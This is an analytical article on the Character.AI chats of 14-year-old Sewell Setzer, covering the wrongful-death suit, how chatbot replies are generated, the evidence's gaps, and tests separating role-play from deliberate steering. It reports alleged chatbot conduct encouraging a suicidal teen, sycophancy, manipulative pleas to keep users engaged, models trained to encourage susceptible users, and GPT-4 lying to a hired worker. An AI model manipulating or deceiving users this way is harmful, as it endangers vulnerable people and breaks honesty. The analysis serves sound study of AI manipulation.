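# The Sewell Setzer conversations on Character.AI: role-play or steering?

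## The case, the app and the question

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024. He had spent the previous ten months using Character.AI, an app where people chat with bots that play fictional characters, celebrities or invented people. He talked mostly with characters from the fantasy series *Game of Thrones*, and he sent his last messages to a chatbot playing one of them, Daenerys Targaryen. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that runs the app, its two founders and Google. It was the first wrongful-death suit against an AI chatbot company, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, a case summary by Tech Justice Law, whose lawyers represent her. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial.

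Most people who have heard of the case know it through four short lines of chat. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) gives them as Garcia alleged them. Sewell promised to come home to Daenerys, and the chatbot asked him to come as soon as possible. He asked what she would say if he could come right now, and the chatbot urged him to. He took his own life moments later. Readers who know what came next will find it hard not to see a machine calling a child to his death, but in a novel the same lines would read as an exchange between separated lovers, one of whom is on his way to the other.

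The question is whether the system behind Daenerys pursued some aim of its own with Sewell or wrote what such a character would plausibly say to a boy who talked to her as he did. Tech Justice Law's lawyers write that the system "repeatedly steered the conversation back to suicide". Steering here means moving a conversation or a person in a direction that the person's own messages did not set. A badly trained model may drift towards certain subjects with everyone without having any goal, so finding steering in a transcript would not by itself show an aim.

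It also helps to separate four questions that people tend to argue about all at once. The first is who steered the chats, which can be studied by reading them line by line. The second is what caused the death, which is a question about the boy's whole life, of which the chats were one part. Who is liable is a legal question. The fourth is whether the model was pursuing a goal, and either answer would leave the other three open.

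### From the first chat to the settlement

Nearly all the dates come from *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (Garcia, 2024) and are one side's allegations. According to Garcia, Sewell began using Character.AI on 14 April 2023, two weeks after his fourteenth birthday. App stores then listed it as suitable for children of 12 and over. By May or June he had become withdrawn, was spending more and more time alone in his bedroom and had quit his school's junior varsity basketball team. By August he was having serious trouble at school. Late in the year he started using his snack money to pay $9.99 a month for the premium version.

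His parents sent him to a therapist, whom he saw five times in November and December 2023. The therapist, who didn't know that Character.AI existed, diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder and recommended less social media. Garcia argues that the app caused his decline. The order of events fits that, but it would also fit if Sewell was becoming unwell for other reasons and retreated into the app, which then made things worse.

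On 23 February 2024 Sewell got into trouble for talking back to a teacher, and his parents took his phone until the end of the school year. He wrote in his journal that he could not stop thinking about "Dany" and would do anything to be with her again. According to Garcia, who learned of it only afterwards, he tried to reach the app through her Kindle and her work computer. On 28 February he found the phone and logged on, and the four lines followed.

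Garcia filed her complaint on 22 October 2024. She sued Character Technologies, the company behind the app, and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had built conversational models at Google before leaving in 2021 to start the company. She also sued Google, alleging that it had contributed money, staff and technology to the product. Her claims included negligence, wrongful death, defective design, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices.

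The defendants asked the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge takes the plaintiff's facts as true and asks only whether they would support a legal claim, so the court described the chats at length in its May 2025 order without confirming any of them. It let most of the claims go forward, including those against Google. It dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the alleged conduct had been directed at Sewell and not at his mother, and it dropped Google's parent company, Alphabet, from the case at Garcia's request.

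The case never went to trial, so no judge or jury weighed evidence about what happened in the chats. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that a court filing on 7 January 2026 announced a settlement agreement between Garcia, Character.AI, its two founders and Google. The companies also settled similar suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. According to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026), the terms are undisclosed and the filings contain no admission of liability. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then dismissed the Florida case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or show good cause to reopen it.

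Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in the autumn of 2025. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). On 2 December it named a newly formed company as the buyer of the app, the brand and the AI models in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reported that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18, and that a judge had not yet approved the sale. Both points matter to anyone who wants to check the story, because the public has seen only part of Sewell's chats.

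### How someone makes a character

Any user can create a Character.AI character by filling in a short form, and Garcia describes each of its fields. The form has spaces for a name, a one-line tagline and a description of up to 500 characters. A character with a famous name, such as Albert Einstein, will tend to talk like that person even if the rest of the form is nearly empty. The greeting is the message that opens every new chat. The definition is the longest field and, by the company's own account, the hardest to understand. It can hold any text, but people mostly fill it with sample dialogue, each line beginning with a speaker's name and a colon, so that the model has a pattern to continue. The maker can keep the character private, share it by link or publish it to everyone.

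Together these fields set the persona, the character the chatbot plays. Users can also describe who *they* are in the story. Character.AI calls this a persona too, so "user persona" is less ambiguous. Sewell had several, including Aegon, Jaeden Targaryen and Daenero, and replies to him often used those names. A message addressed to Daenero was addressed to a character in a story Sewell had helped set up, but a real boy was reading it.

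The greeting is the only message in a chat that the character's maker wrote. The company's language model generated everything the character said after that, except replies that a user had edited, which the app marked as edited. Garcia's lawyers had a legal reason to press this point, because American law largely shields websites from liability for what other people post on them. But the company's own instructions support them. The app printed the maker's username beside the greeting because the system had not generated that text. Makers also could not read other people's chats with their characters. So no person was typing Daenerys's replies, and the person who wrote her description could not have watched the conversations go wrong.

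Garcia's tests suggest that a character's definition did not constrain the model much. Her team created a character whose definition ruled out kissing or any sexual contact, but the character kissed the tester after a few exchanges. The tests lasted about two hours in total and were run by one side in a lawsuit, though the result is what one would expect from the way these systems work.

### How a model writes a reply

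A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word that might come next. (Strictly it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The software draws one of them, the likelier ones more often, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the slightly longer text, until the reply is complete. If *c* is the text the model starts from and *w*₁, *w*₂, *w*₃ are the words of the reply, then the chance of getting exactly that reply is

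P(reply | *c*) = P(*w*₁ | *c*) × P(*w*₂ | *c*, *w*₁) × P(*w*₃ | *c*, *w*₁, *w*₂) × …

Everything specific to one conversation reaches the model through the text *c*, which has to fit into the context window, the stretch of text the model can read when it writes a reply. In a Character.AI chat, *c* probably held the character's name and definition, the user persona, the greeting and as many of the latest messages as would fit. Only the company knows how much the user persona affected the replies. Without a separate memory feature, anything that has dropped out of the window doesn't affect later replies. A character can seem to remember someone because the earlier messages are still in the window and the model rereads them for each reply.

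This explains why an instruction such as "she never kisses anyone" can fail. The instruction is one more sentence in *c*, not a rule that the software enforces. It makes kissing less likely, but a page of flirtation further down makes it more likely again. Similarly, in a romance that has run for weeks, each tender message, from either side, raises the odds that the next one will be tender too. Since the software draws the words partly by chance, any line that Sewell received was one of many he might have received at that point.

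The result feels like a person because models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, much of it dialogue and fiction. To predict a lonely queen's next line, a model has to pick up how lonely queens talk in stories, what they want and how they answer a lover who says goodbye. "I miss you" is a likely line at that point, and the model can produce it without feeling or planning anything. We can call this in-character completion, meaning that the model writes what the character would plausibly say next, given the story so far.

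A chatbot that predicts one word at a time could still be steering a conversation, just as a chess program that picks one move at a time can still be playing to win. We can't infer from word-by-word output what shaped the probabilities of the words. Companies go on training a model after it has learned to imitate text, and that further training can favour some kinds of reply over others. Garcia cites press reports that Character.AI ran a closed loop in those years, in which it trained its own model, used it for the chatbots and fed users' chats back into training. If that loop favoured replies that kept people talking, the model may have learned to produce clingy replies without ever representing a goal of keeping users.

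One product of such training is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, validate or please the user. Garcia's team tried to show it with a character called Maggie Lawson, whose definition stated that she would never agree to tell anyone a story. When the tester asked her for a story about Montana, she told one immediately. I would not rely much on this example. Ordinary text prediction also explains it, since in most writing a request for a story is followed by a story. The same difficulty arises in Sewell's conversations, where the material is far graver. A reply that goes along with him may reflect sycophancy or just be the natural next line of the scene, and the text often fits both explanations.

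### What the court did not have to decide

None of the claims in the lawsuit depended on the answer to this question. For negligence, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida asked whether releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. For product liability, it focused on design choices, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, which it distinguished from the ideas expressed in the chats. Some of Garcia's claims rested on strict liability, which doesn't require proof of negligence or ill intent. Where state of mind mattered, it was that of a person or company. For example, to hold Google liable for aiding and abetting, Garcia had to allege that Google actually knew the product was defective.

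The court came closest to considering the model itself when it discussed free speech. The defendants argued that the chatbot's output was speech, which users had a constitutional right to receive. The court asked whether strings of words from a language model express anything in the legal sense. It drew on a question Justice Amy Coney Barrett had raised in an earlier case about whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company hands a decision to an AI tool. It left the matter open, writing that it was "not prepared to hold" that the output is speech at that stage. Tech Justice Law reports this as a conclusion that chatbot outputs lack the human intent that speech requires, which goes further than the order does. Even that conclusion would have been about people's intent and would not have settled whether the model had an aim.

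Garcia's case did not depend on the model having a goal. She alleges that the companies designed a product to hook children and abused her son through it. A jury could have found for her on every remaining count without believing that the model had a goal. Jurors who believed it had one could still have found against her, for example because she had not proved causation.

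## What survives of the conversations and how reliable it is

The public doesn't have the complete, ordered messages needed to work out who steered these chats. Sewell talked to Daenerys almost daily from the summer of 2023, according to the New York Times Magazine article *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (Barron, 2025). The messages now public from those months would probably fill a few dozen pages, and people preparing a lawsuit chose most of them.

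### How the chats reached the public

Sewell's parents had linked his Apple account to his mother's email. After his death, Barron writes, Garcia reset the password, got into his Character.AI profile and recovered some of his exchanges. She also found a journal in his bedroom, and she sent everything to a lawyer.

Garcia could recover only the chats that still existed in the accounts she knew about, so the material was first selected by chance. In her complaint, she gives two user names and adds that there may have been others. Probably only the company could tell whether Sewell deleted any chats.

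Garcia's lawyers made the second selection, and they picked passages that supported her claims. As a hypothetical example, if Daenerys had responded to talk of suicide fifty times and tried to dissuade Sewell in forty-eight of those replies, the lawyers could have quoted the other two accurately and still given readers a wrong idea of how she usually replied. Barron mentions a character called "Are-you-feeling-okay", which in September 2023 urged Sewell to talk to his family or contact a suicide hotline. Lawyers suing the company had little reason to feature that reply. The selection could also make the company look better than the full record would, since Garcia's lawyers may have missed worse messages in chats they could not open.

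Journalists also choose which messages to quote. Barron published several exchanges for the first time and gave rough dates, which the lawyers mostly did not. But he presents the chats as a story, and readers can't see how many messages lie between two quoted lines. He also doesn't say who gave him the new material.

### What each item contains

Garcia's complaint of October 2024 includes screenshots of chats with Daenerys, two other *Game of Thrones* characters and a teacher called Mrs. Barnes. Most show a single moment without a date, and Garcia places the teacher chat only "sometime prior to his death". Readers therefore can't tell from the screenshots whether the replies changed over the ten months. In one passage about suicide, Garcia paraphrases what Sewell wrote but quotes the chatbot's reply, so news reports can easily repeat the reply without the message that prompted it.

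Exhibit A, attached to the complaint, is more useful. It is 15 pages long, and Garcia describes it as a "full transcript" of one interaction between Sewell and Daenerys. Readers can at least see who raised a subject and what came next. But Garcia's lawyers decided which conversation to attach. She later pointed senators to an Exhibit A from her amended complaint as an example of the sexual messages, so the lawyers may well have chosen it for that reason, in which case it might not be typical of how Daenerys talked about other subjects.

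Two more transcripts follow in the same filing, and readers could mistake them for Sewell's. The human speaker appears as "Child", and the chatbot characters are a stepsister and a chief executive. The only user name that appears is not among those Garcia gives for her son. Nothing ties these chats to him, so they aren't evidence of what the Daenerys chatbot wrote.

The amended complaints seem to have added little transcript material. The three exhibits to the July 2025 version are each exactly one page longer than the originals, which suggests they are the same documents with new cover sheets.

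The May 2025 court order is the most convenient place to read the chats, because the judge reproduced three exchanges as plain text. She took them from Garcia's amended complaint, though, so a newspaper that quotes "court documents" is quoting the plaintiff's selection at third hand. The copying introduced at least one error, since the order puts the last evening in 2025 instead of 2024. The order also leaves out context. In the exchange where Daenerys asks Sewell to stay loyal, his first words are "I won't. Just for you, Dany," which plainly answer a message the order doesn't include. Barron puts the same request for loyalty straight after an exchange about coming home, a connection that readers can't see in the order.

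Garcia testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025. The papers attached to *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025) are mostly court filings, and the transcript among them appears to be Exhibit A again. The order of the attachments doesn't match her footnotes. For example, her lawyers' filing that mentions unpublished messages is under D, but her footnote places it under B.

Sewell wrote the journal by hand, so there is little doubt that the words are his, but it is evidence of what he believed rather than of what the model produced. In one undated entry he wrote that he and Daenerys both "get really depressed and go crazy" when they are apart. He may have been repeating something the character had told him or imagining her side of it. Garcia and Barron have each published a few entries, and the rest of the journal remains private.

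The police report is the only item compiled outside the family and the lawsuit. Barron writes that a detective unlocked the phone with a passcode from Garcia and found Character.AI open on the screen. Garcia reproduces passages from a supplemental report dated 14 June 2024, and she cites the police for the claim that Sewell's last act was to log on and tell Daenerys he was coming home. This is decent evidence that the last conversation happened. The police were investigating how Sewell died and had no reason to study ten months of role-play, so we can't learn much about the earlier chats from their report.

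### Who wrote the words on the screen

Even a complete transcript would not reliably show what the model wrote, because users could rewrite a chatbot's replies. Garcia acknowledges that some replies in Sewell's chats are labeled "edited" and that she cannot see what the model originally wrote. She suggests that the originals may have been more harmful, but they may also have been milder. A user might rewrite a reply to make it more explicit, to tone it down or just to correct a name. An edited reply is evidence of what the person using the account wanted the character to say, but weak evidence about the model.

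An edit could also affect replies that nobody touched, because it changes the text in the context window. Let *c* be the conversation so far, *r* the reply the model wrote and *r*′ the version the user put in its place. Assuming the app passed the edited version back to the model, as one would expect, the chance of any later reply was

P(next reply | *c*, *r*′) and not P(next reply | *c*, *r*).

The model would then have treated *r*′ as something Daenerys had said and continued in the same vein. A later message with no label could be entirely in the model's words and still follow a lead that Sewell had written for her. A reader would have to check every earlier reply still in the context window to rule this out for any striking line.

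Garcia believes that nobody edited the replies in her screenshots unless the label appears. She claims this "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party thinks is true but can't vouch for firsthand. The typed excerpts in the court order, her testimony and Barron's article have no labels, so readers can't make even this basic check. Garcia writes that the company has, or ought to have, the originals, which would put it in a much better position to check.

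Users could choose among replies as well as rewrite them. Character.AI let people pass over a reply and ask for another, as many chatbot apps do. The model writes every word of the reply that survives, so it would presumably carry no "edited" label, but the user has picked it from a batch. If a single reply has probability *p* of containing, say, a plea to come home, then the chance that at least one of *k* replies contains it is

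1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

If *p* is 5 per cent, the chance that at least one of ten replies contains such a plea is about 40 per cent. A boy who wanted to hear one could have found it fairly quickly, and the transcript would make it look like the model's ordinary answer. No public document shows whether Sewell chose among replies in this way, or how often.

The company's filter also affected what people saw. In one of the two transcripts that are not Sewell's, replies repeatedly break off, followed by a notice that the AI sometimes produces text outside the company's guidelines. The character then carries on in the next message. Any reply in Sewell's chats that seems abrupt might have been cut off by a filter.

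A filing by Garcia's own lawyers raises another doubt about authorship. In the September 2025 filing, which Garcia attached to her testimony, they write that Sewell "created characters" that produced sexual messages and encouraged suicide. This may be loose wording for chatting with characters that other people had made. But if he did create any Daenerys he talked to, he wrote her greeting and description, and some of what the model seems to have introduced could have come from his instructions. The public excerpts don't show whether he did, though it would be easy to find out from the company's records.

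### The same lines in different versions

The last exchange is the best-known text in the case, but its wording varies between sources. In the amended complaint, as the judge quotes it, Sewell asks what Daenerys would say if he "could come home right now". Barron quotes the same words, but Garcia's testimony gives "come home to you right now". The reply in the court's version is "... please do my sweet king". Garcia and Barron tidied the punctuation and dropped the opening dots.

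A change to the previous message matters more. The judge's version begins "I love you too, Daenero", using the name of Sewell's user persona, but Barron's version leaves out the name. Barron probably cut it to avoid confusing people with an unexplained name, but it is one of the few signs of role-play in the exchange.

Accounts of the timing differ too. Garcia wrote in her complaint that Sewell died "just seconds" after the chatbot told him to come home as soon as possible, which was not the chatbot's last message. The judge wrote "moments". In her testimony Garcia said "minutes later", but she was describing when she found her son, so this may not contradict the others. None of these accounts gives a time for the final message, so arguments about how directly it led to his death can't rely on exact timing.

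### The messages Garcia was not allowed to read

Garcia told the senators that Sewell wrote more than the four famous lines in the minutes before his death, and that her lawyers had read these other messages. She said she had not been allowed to read them herself because Character Technologies claimed they were confidential trade secrets. She called this unconscionable.

A trade secret is normally information that a business values because competitors don't have it, such as a formula or a list of customers. It is a strange term for a child's last messages. The company may have meant that the logs as a whole could reveal something about how the product worked, but its explanation isn't public. In American lawsuits, one side fairly often hands over documents on condition that only the other side's lawyers read them.

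In the September 2025 filing, the lawyers describe a message that Sewell sent to his chatbot character "just minutes before he took his own life" and call it their most significant evidence so far that the app caused his death. The message has been removed from the public copy. The lawyers also questioned Noam Shazeer about it under oath, but his answer is missing too. The message might make the last exchange look quite different, either more like role-play or more like steering.

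The lawyers cite a spreadsheet as their source for the message, which suggests they were working from an export of the company's data and no longer from screenshots. Such an export would normally give the time of each message and might also show edits and discarded replies. It may be the best record of the conversations that exists outside the company.

### What the settlement and the bankruptcy did to the rest

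A trial would have made much of this public. In September 2025 Garcia's lawyers told the judge that discovery, the stage at which each side hands over documents, was far from complete. It was due to run until 4 May 2026, and Barron reported that the judge had set the trial for November. The parties settled in January 2026, so no engineer had to explain in open court how the app stored edited replies, and the spreadsheet never went before a jury.

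The spreadsheet is numbered 194-24 in the court's file, so a copy may outlast the company. An outsider could ask the judge to unseal it. American courts recognise a public right to see court records, but the judge would have to weigh that right against the privacy of a dead child and his family, and the request could easily fail.

The company's own records are in a more precarious position. After filing for bankruptcy, Character Technologies put the app and its users' chats up for sale. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that a company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition was formed on 13 November and became the lead bidder the next day. The judge made Character.AI reveal that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was behind the bidder. The attorneys general of 42 states tried to block the sale. They said the data covered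 more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to minors.

The states also complained that the contract would not require the buyer to honour users' requests to delete their data, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* reported that the sale included, as well as chats, the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. If Sewell had such a score, it would help show what the company's systems had detected about him.

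Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a bid worth over $32 million. The bankruptcy court in Delaware scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete the sale around the end of the month. The sale excludes the accounts and data of under-18s, and in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* the company doesn't explain what will happen to those accounts and data.

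Sewell was 14, so his chats should be among the excluded records, but that depends on how the company sorts its users. Infobae notes that the states' figure of 2.1 million minors counts people who gave an age under 18 when they registered. Many teenagers give a false age. If his accounts are excluded, the bankrupt company could delete them or keep them for a while. CNA reported that it still faced state investigations and private lawsuits, and companies in that position generally have a duty to preserve relevant evidence. Most parents would want the records deleted, with good reason, but deletion would also remove the only full set of conversations against which anyone could check the excerpts.

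### Grading the evidence

In the table below, completeness means how much of the surrounding conversation a reader can see, and authorship means how confident a reader can be about who wrote the words.

| Evidence | Who selected it | Completeness | Authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots in the complaint | Garcia's lawyers | Low: single moments, mostly undated | Fair: the "edited" label is visible, the original reply is not |
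| Exhibit A | Garcia's lawyers | Fair: one conversation out of many | Fair, for the same reason |
| Exchanges in the May 2025 order | Garcia's lawyers, then the judge | Low: excerpts start and stop mid-conversation | Weak: typed text without labels |
| Last lines in the Senate testimony | Garcia | Very low: one question and one reply | Weak: no labels, and the wording differs |
| Chats in the magazine article | Barron | Low: many chats, with gaps the reader can't see | Weak: no labels, and at least one name missing |
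| Journal | Garcia and Barron | Low: a handful of entries | Strong for Sewell's beliefs, none for the model's replies |
| Police report | Police, then Garcia's lawyers | Low: mainly the last evening | Fair: police examined the phone itself |
| Spreadsheet in the court file | Probably the company, from its logs | Unknown, perhaps the fullest copy outside the company | Potentially strong, if it records edits and discarded replies |
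| The company's own records | Nobody yet | Potentially complete, apart from anything already deleted | Potentially strong, if the company kept the originals |

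## What role-play and deliberate steering would each look like in a transcript

Readers of the published excerpts of Sewell's chats already know that he died by suicide, so almost any tender or possessive line can look like part of a plan. It helps to decide before reading what a plan would look like and what else could produce the same words.

In the 1970s, several researchers believed they had taught chimpanzees and gorillas to use language, largely because of anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee called Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals people don't want, is repeating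 the same mistakes. They cite the well-known story that the language model GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him. Retellings tend to omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

Summerfield and his co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute want researchers to state the more ordinary explanations in advance and to count how often a behaviour occurs. The public part of Sewell's chats doesn't allow much counting, but the rival explanations are easy to state.

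### Four explanations for one plea

Suppose a user tells a romantic character that he has to go to sleep, and she begs him to stay a little longer. At least four processes could produce that reply.

The simplest explanation is in-character completion. A lonely queen in a love story would probably beg, so the model writes a queen who begs. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) compare a chatbot to an actor in improvised theatre, who works out the part as the scene goes on. They write that because the love triangle is such a familiar plot, a chatbot with the right prompt will start playing the rejected lover. If in-character completion is the whole explanation, the pleading should suit the character and the genre, and it should mostly disappear if a geography tutor replaces the queen.

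Shanahan and his co-authors also show why a character who talks about her plans may not have any. They imagine a game of Twenty Questions in which the chatbot is supposed to think of an object but doesn't commit to one. If the player gives up, asks for the answer and then regenerates it, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. A queen who hints at a secret plan might likewise describe a new one each time somebody regenerates her answer.

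In user-led completion, the user has set up the character's plea, perhaps by writing that he hates leaving her and wishes she would stop him. Sycophancy makes the model more likely to go along with what he seems to want. On this account, the theme should appear in his messages before hers, and her intensity should follow his. If he writes that he has school tomorrow and says goodnight, she should let him go.

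A chatbot can do a lot of damage by agreeing with a user, even if it has no belief of its own to promote. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes simulated conversations between a chatbot and a perfectly rational user who starts out undecided between two hypotheses. The more sycophantic the chatbot was, the more simulated users became at least 99 per cent sure of the false hypothesis.

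If the company's training had favoured replies that kept people typing, many characters would plead with many users, including new ones, even where the persona gave no reason for it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) collected 1,200 replies to goodbyes on six companion apps, including Character.AI, and identified six manipulative tactics, such as hinting at something the user would miss or implying that leaving would hurt the chatbot. An AI model played the user and said goodbye after only four replies. Some of the characters may have had clingy personas, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of training. But it suggests that a chatbot can plead with a user to stay without a long relationship or a long-term plan.

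With goal-directed influence, the system selects the plea because it will move the user towards some outcome, so the wording should change when it stops working. If begging failed, the queen might try guilt, then a cliffhanger, then a practical reason to stay, and she would stop pressing once the user agreed. She might also say things that spoil the story if they would influence the user.

### How the explanations combine

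In almost any romantic chat, the model's replies both fit the character and follow the user's lead, because the user's messages are part of the text that defines the character. Shanahan and his co-authors point out that a user can coax a character into a different role without meaning to. In the same conversation, training shaped by engagement can also make certain lines more likely.

Training of that kind can also lead to goal-directed influence. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users described a temptation, such as drugs or theft, and some of them rewarded the model for encouraging it. The model learned to encourage those users while still giving sensible advice to everyone else, even when only 2 per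 cent of users were susceptible. It recognised them by cues in their background.

That looks a lot like choosing a victim, but the model may only have learned to encourage people who sound dependent, without working out what would happen to them. The researchers gave their models a hidden scratchpad to reason in and found some strategic thinking about users, but more often the reasoning justified whatever the training had rewarded. The study's conversations were also only one or two exchanges long, whereas Setzer talked with the chatbots for ten months.

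It is better to ask whether goal-directed influence played any part, or whether some mixture of the other three processes can account for everything. Asking which one of the four was at work makes little sense because they mix so easily.

### What would make it manipulation

People often call a chatbot's pleading manipulative without saying whether they mean the chatbot has a goal. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) breaks manipulation into four parts: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. It doesn't settle on a definition, because each part has problems. In the strictest sense, a reply is manipulation only if it has all four.

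A model has an incentive to behave in a certain way if that behaviour would have earned it a better score in training. A company that rewards engagement gives its model an incentive to be clingy, but the model may never become clingy, for instance because the training was too short for it to learn the behaviour. A model can also pick up manipulative lines just by imitating novels.

Intent is harder to assess. Carroll and his co-authors write that a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Leaving intent out would make the definition too broad, since it would cover a harmful line the model produced once by chance, but including it requires a way to measure it.

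Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose one. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would no longer have a reason to act once somebody guaranteed that outcome anyway. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and if they were certain to grow regardless, she would stop. A man who burns down his garage for the insurance money doesn't intend to destroy the neighbour's car, because a guarantee that the car would burn anyway would not make him put down the matches. If *B*(*s*) is what the system does in situation *s*, then in simplified form the evidence for intending outcome *o* is that

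*B*(*s* with *o* guaranteed) ≠ *B*(*s*)

In one experiment, researchers instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, the model hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user's question already contained the word "banana", the model stopped hinting. When the user suggested an apple instead, the model praised the apple and went back to hinting.

They admit that the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user named the explosive and said he already knew how to make it. Naming the explosive may have made the model recognise what it was translating. That explanation is at least as likely as the naive reading, which is that GPT-4 had intended to teach him.

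Romantic characters pose a further difficulty. Suppose a tester changed the story so that the absent lover had already come home, and the queen stopped asking him to come. By this definition, she had intended her plea to bring him home, but any writer would have had her stop then. A more useful test would set the character's interests against the suspected aim. If the queen had her lover beside her and still kept finding reasons why he must send one more message, the story would explain less of her behaviour.

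Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change him. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from him. This definition fits a companion app awkwardly. When a queen begs a user to stay, she states her wish openly, but he may not know that the company gains if he stays, or that training may have favoured replies like hers. Carroll and his co-authors leave open which kind of ignorance should count. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which applies the same ideas to European law, treats covertness as a useful proxy that sometimes backfires.

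The usual test for harm is whether the person would have been better off overall if the action had not happened, but nobody can observe Sewell's life without the app. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separates harm in the process from harm in the outcome. Subverting someone's judgement is a process harm even if nothing bad follows, and an outcome can be terrible without any reply having subverted the person's judgement. A transcript can contain evidence about the process, but the outcome depends on much that happened away from the screen.

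### Why an out-of-character line need not have a goal behind it

A reply that doesn't fit the character at all could occur without the system having goals of its own. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes several things that could lie behind a persona, and most of them involve no planning. Marks, Lindsey and Olah work at the AI company Anthropic and are writing about assistants like its Claude, but much of their argument also applies to fictional characters.

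On one view, the model is an alien agent that wears the persona as a mask and could take it off. On the opposite view, it is like a computer's operating system, which runs the character but has no goals of its own. Marks and his co-authors also describe an intermediate view, in which training produces a simple mechanism that selects the persona. If a company trained for engagement, this mechanism might learn to switch to whichever persona held a user's attention. The system as a whole would then have a drive towards engagement that none of its characters had. This drive would go beyond the persona, but the mechanism could be crude pattern-matching that doesn't represent the user's future.

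The direction may also come from the story itself. A model trained on thousands of tragedies may continue a doomed romance towards a tragic ending, although neither the character nor anything behind her intends one. The cause can also be more mundane, such as a content filter or a model that isn't good enough to keep the character consistent.

Still, training can affect more than the character's own lines. Marks and his co-authors gave Claude an unfinished message in which a *user* was about to flip a coin. Heads meant that Claude would get a harmless probability problem, and tails meant a request to help poison a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over many versions of the experiment, the same model before its assistant training usually gave each side about an even chance. So the assistant's preference had affected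 what the model wrote for the user. The researchers don't think this settles how much agency lies outside the persona, and biasing a coin toss is far less than campaigning to influence somebody. But saying that everything a chatbot writes is role-play would be too quick a way to dismiss such agency. Shanahan and his co-authors come closest to saying that, but they were discussing models before any such further training, and they warn that their account may start to break down after it.

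### Six signs to look for

The examples in the table are invented. A chat passes an item if it contains the sign in a form that is hard to explain by role-play and the user's lead.

| Sign | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| The character introduces a theme unprompted | During a chat about homework, a queen urges the user to drop his best friend, whom nobody has criticised | The user complains about his friend, and the queen agrees that he deserves better |
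| It returns to the theme after the user moves on | He changes the subject three times, and each time she works her way back to the friend | She mentions the friend once more, two messages after he did |
| It changes tactics when he refuses | She tries flattery, then guilt, then an invented rumour, all aimed at ending the friendship | She repeats herself, or sulks and lets it go |
| It breaks character to serve an aim | The medieval queen explains how to switch off the app's time limit | The medieval queen solves an equation because he asked her to |
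| The aim recurs across unrelated chats | A queen, a detective and a history teacher all turn him against the same friend, whom he has barely mentioned to any of them | Three jealous lovers all ask him to be faithful |
| It hides the aim | She denies having anything against the friend and goes on undermining him | She claims to live in a castle |

A theme is unprompted only if nothing in the context window suggests it, and that includes the character's definition, the greeting and any reply the user has edited. An excerpt that begins mid-conversation isn't enough to show that a theme was unprompted.

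Returning to a theme is weak evidence of deliberate steering by itself, because the earlier messages are usually still in the context window and shape the replies. The evidence gets stronger the harder the user tries to change the subject. Psychologists also use persistence to measure motivation in people. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) mentions one such test, in which people look for words in a set of letters that sometimes contains none.

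A change of tactics is probably the most informative sign of deliberate steering. Carroll and his co-authors suggest that a system seems to be planning if it adapts to keep or increase its influence over someone. But spurned lovers in fiction also plead and then threaten, so a change of tactics is evidence of steering only if the different tactics all push toward something the plot doesn't require.

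To illustrate breaking character, Marks and his co-authors imagine an actor who has Hamlet call for higher pay for actors. The line is out of place in the play and benefits the actor. An out-of-place line that doesn't benefit the actor may just be a mistake.

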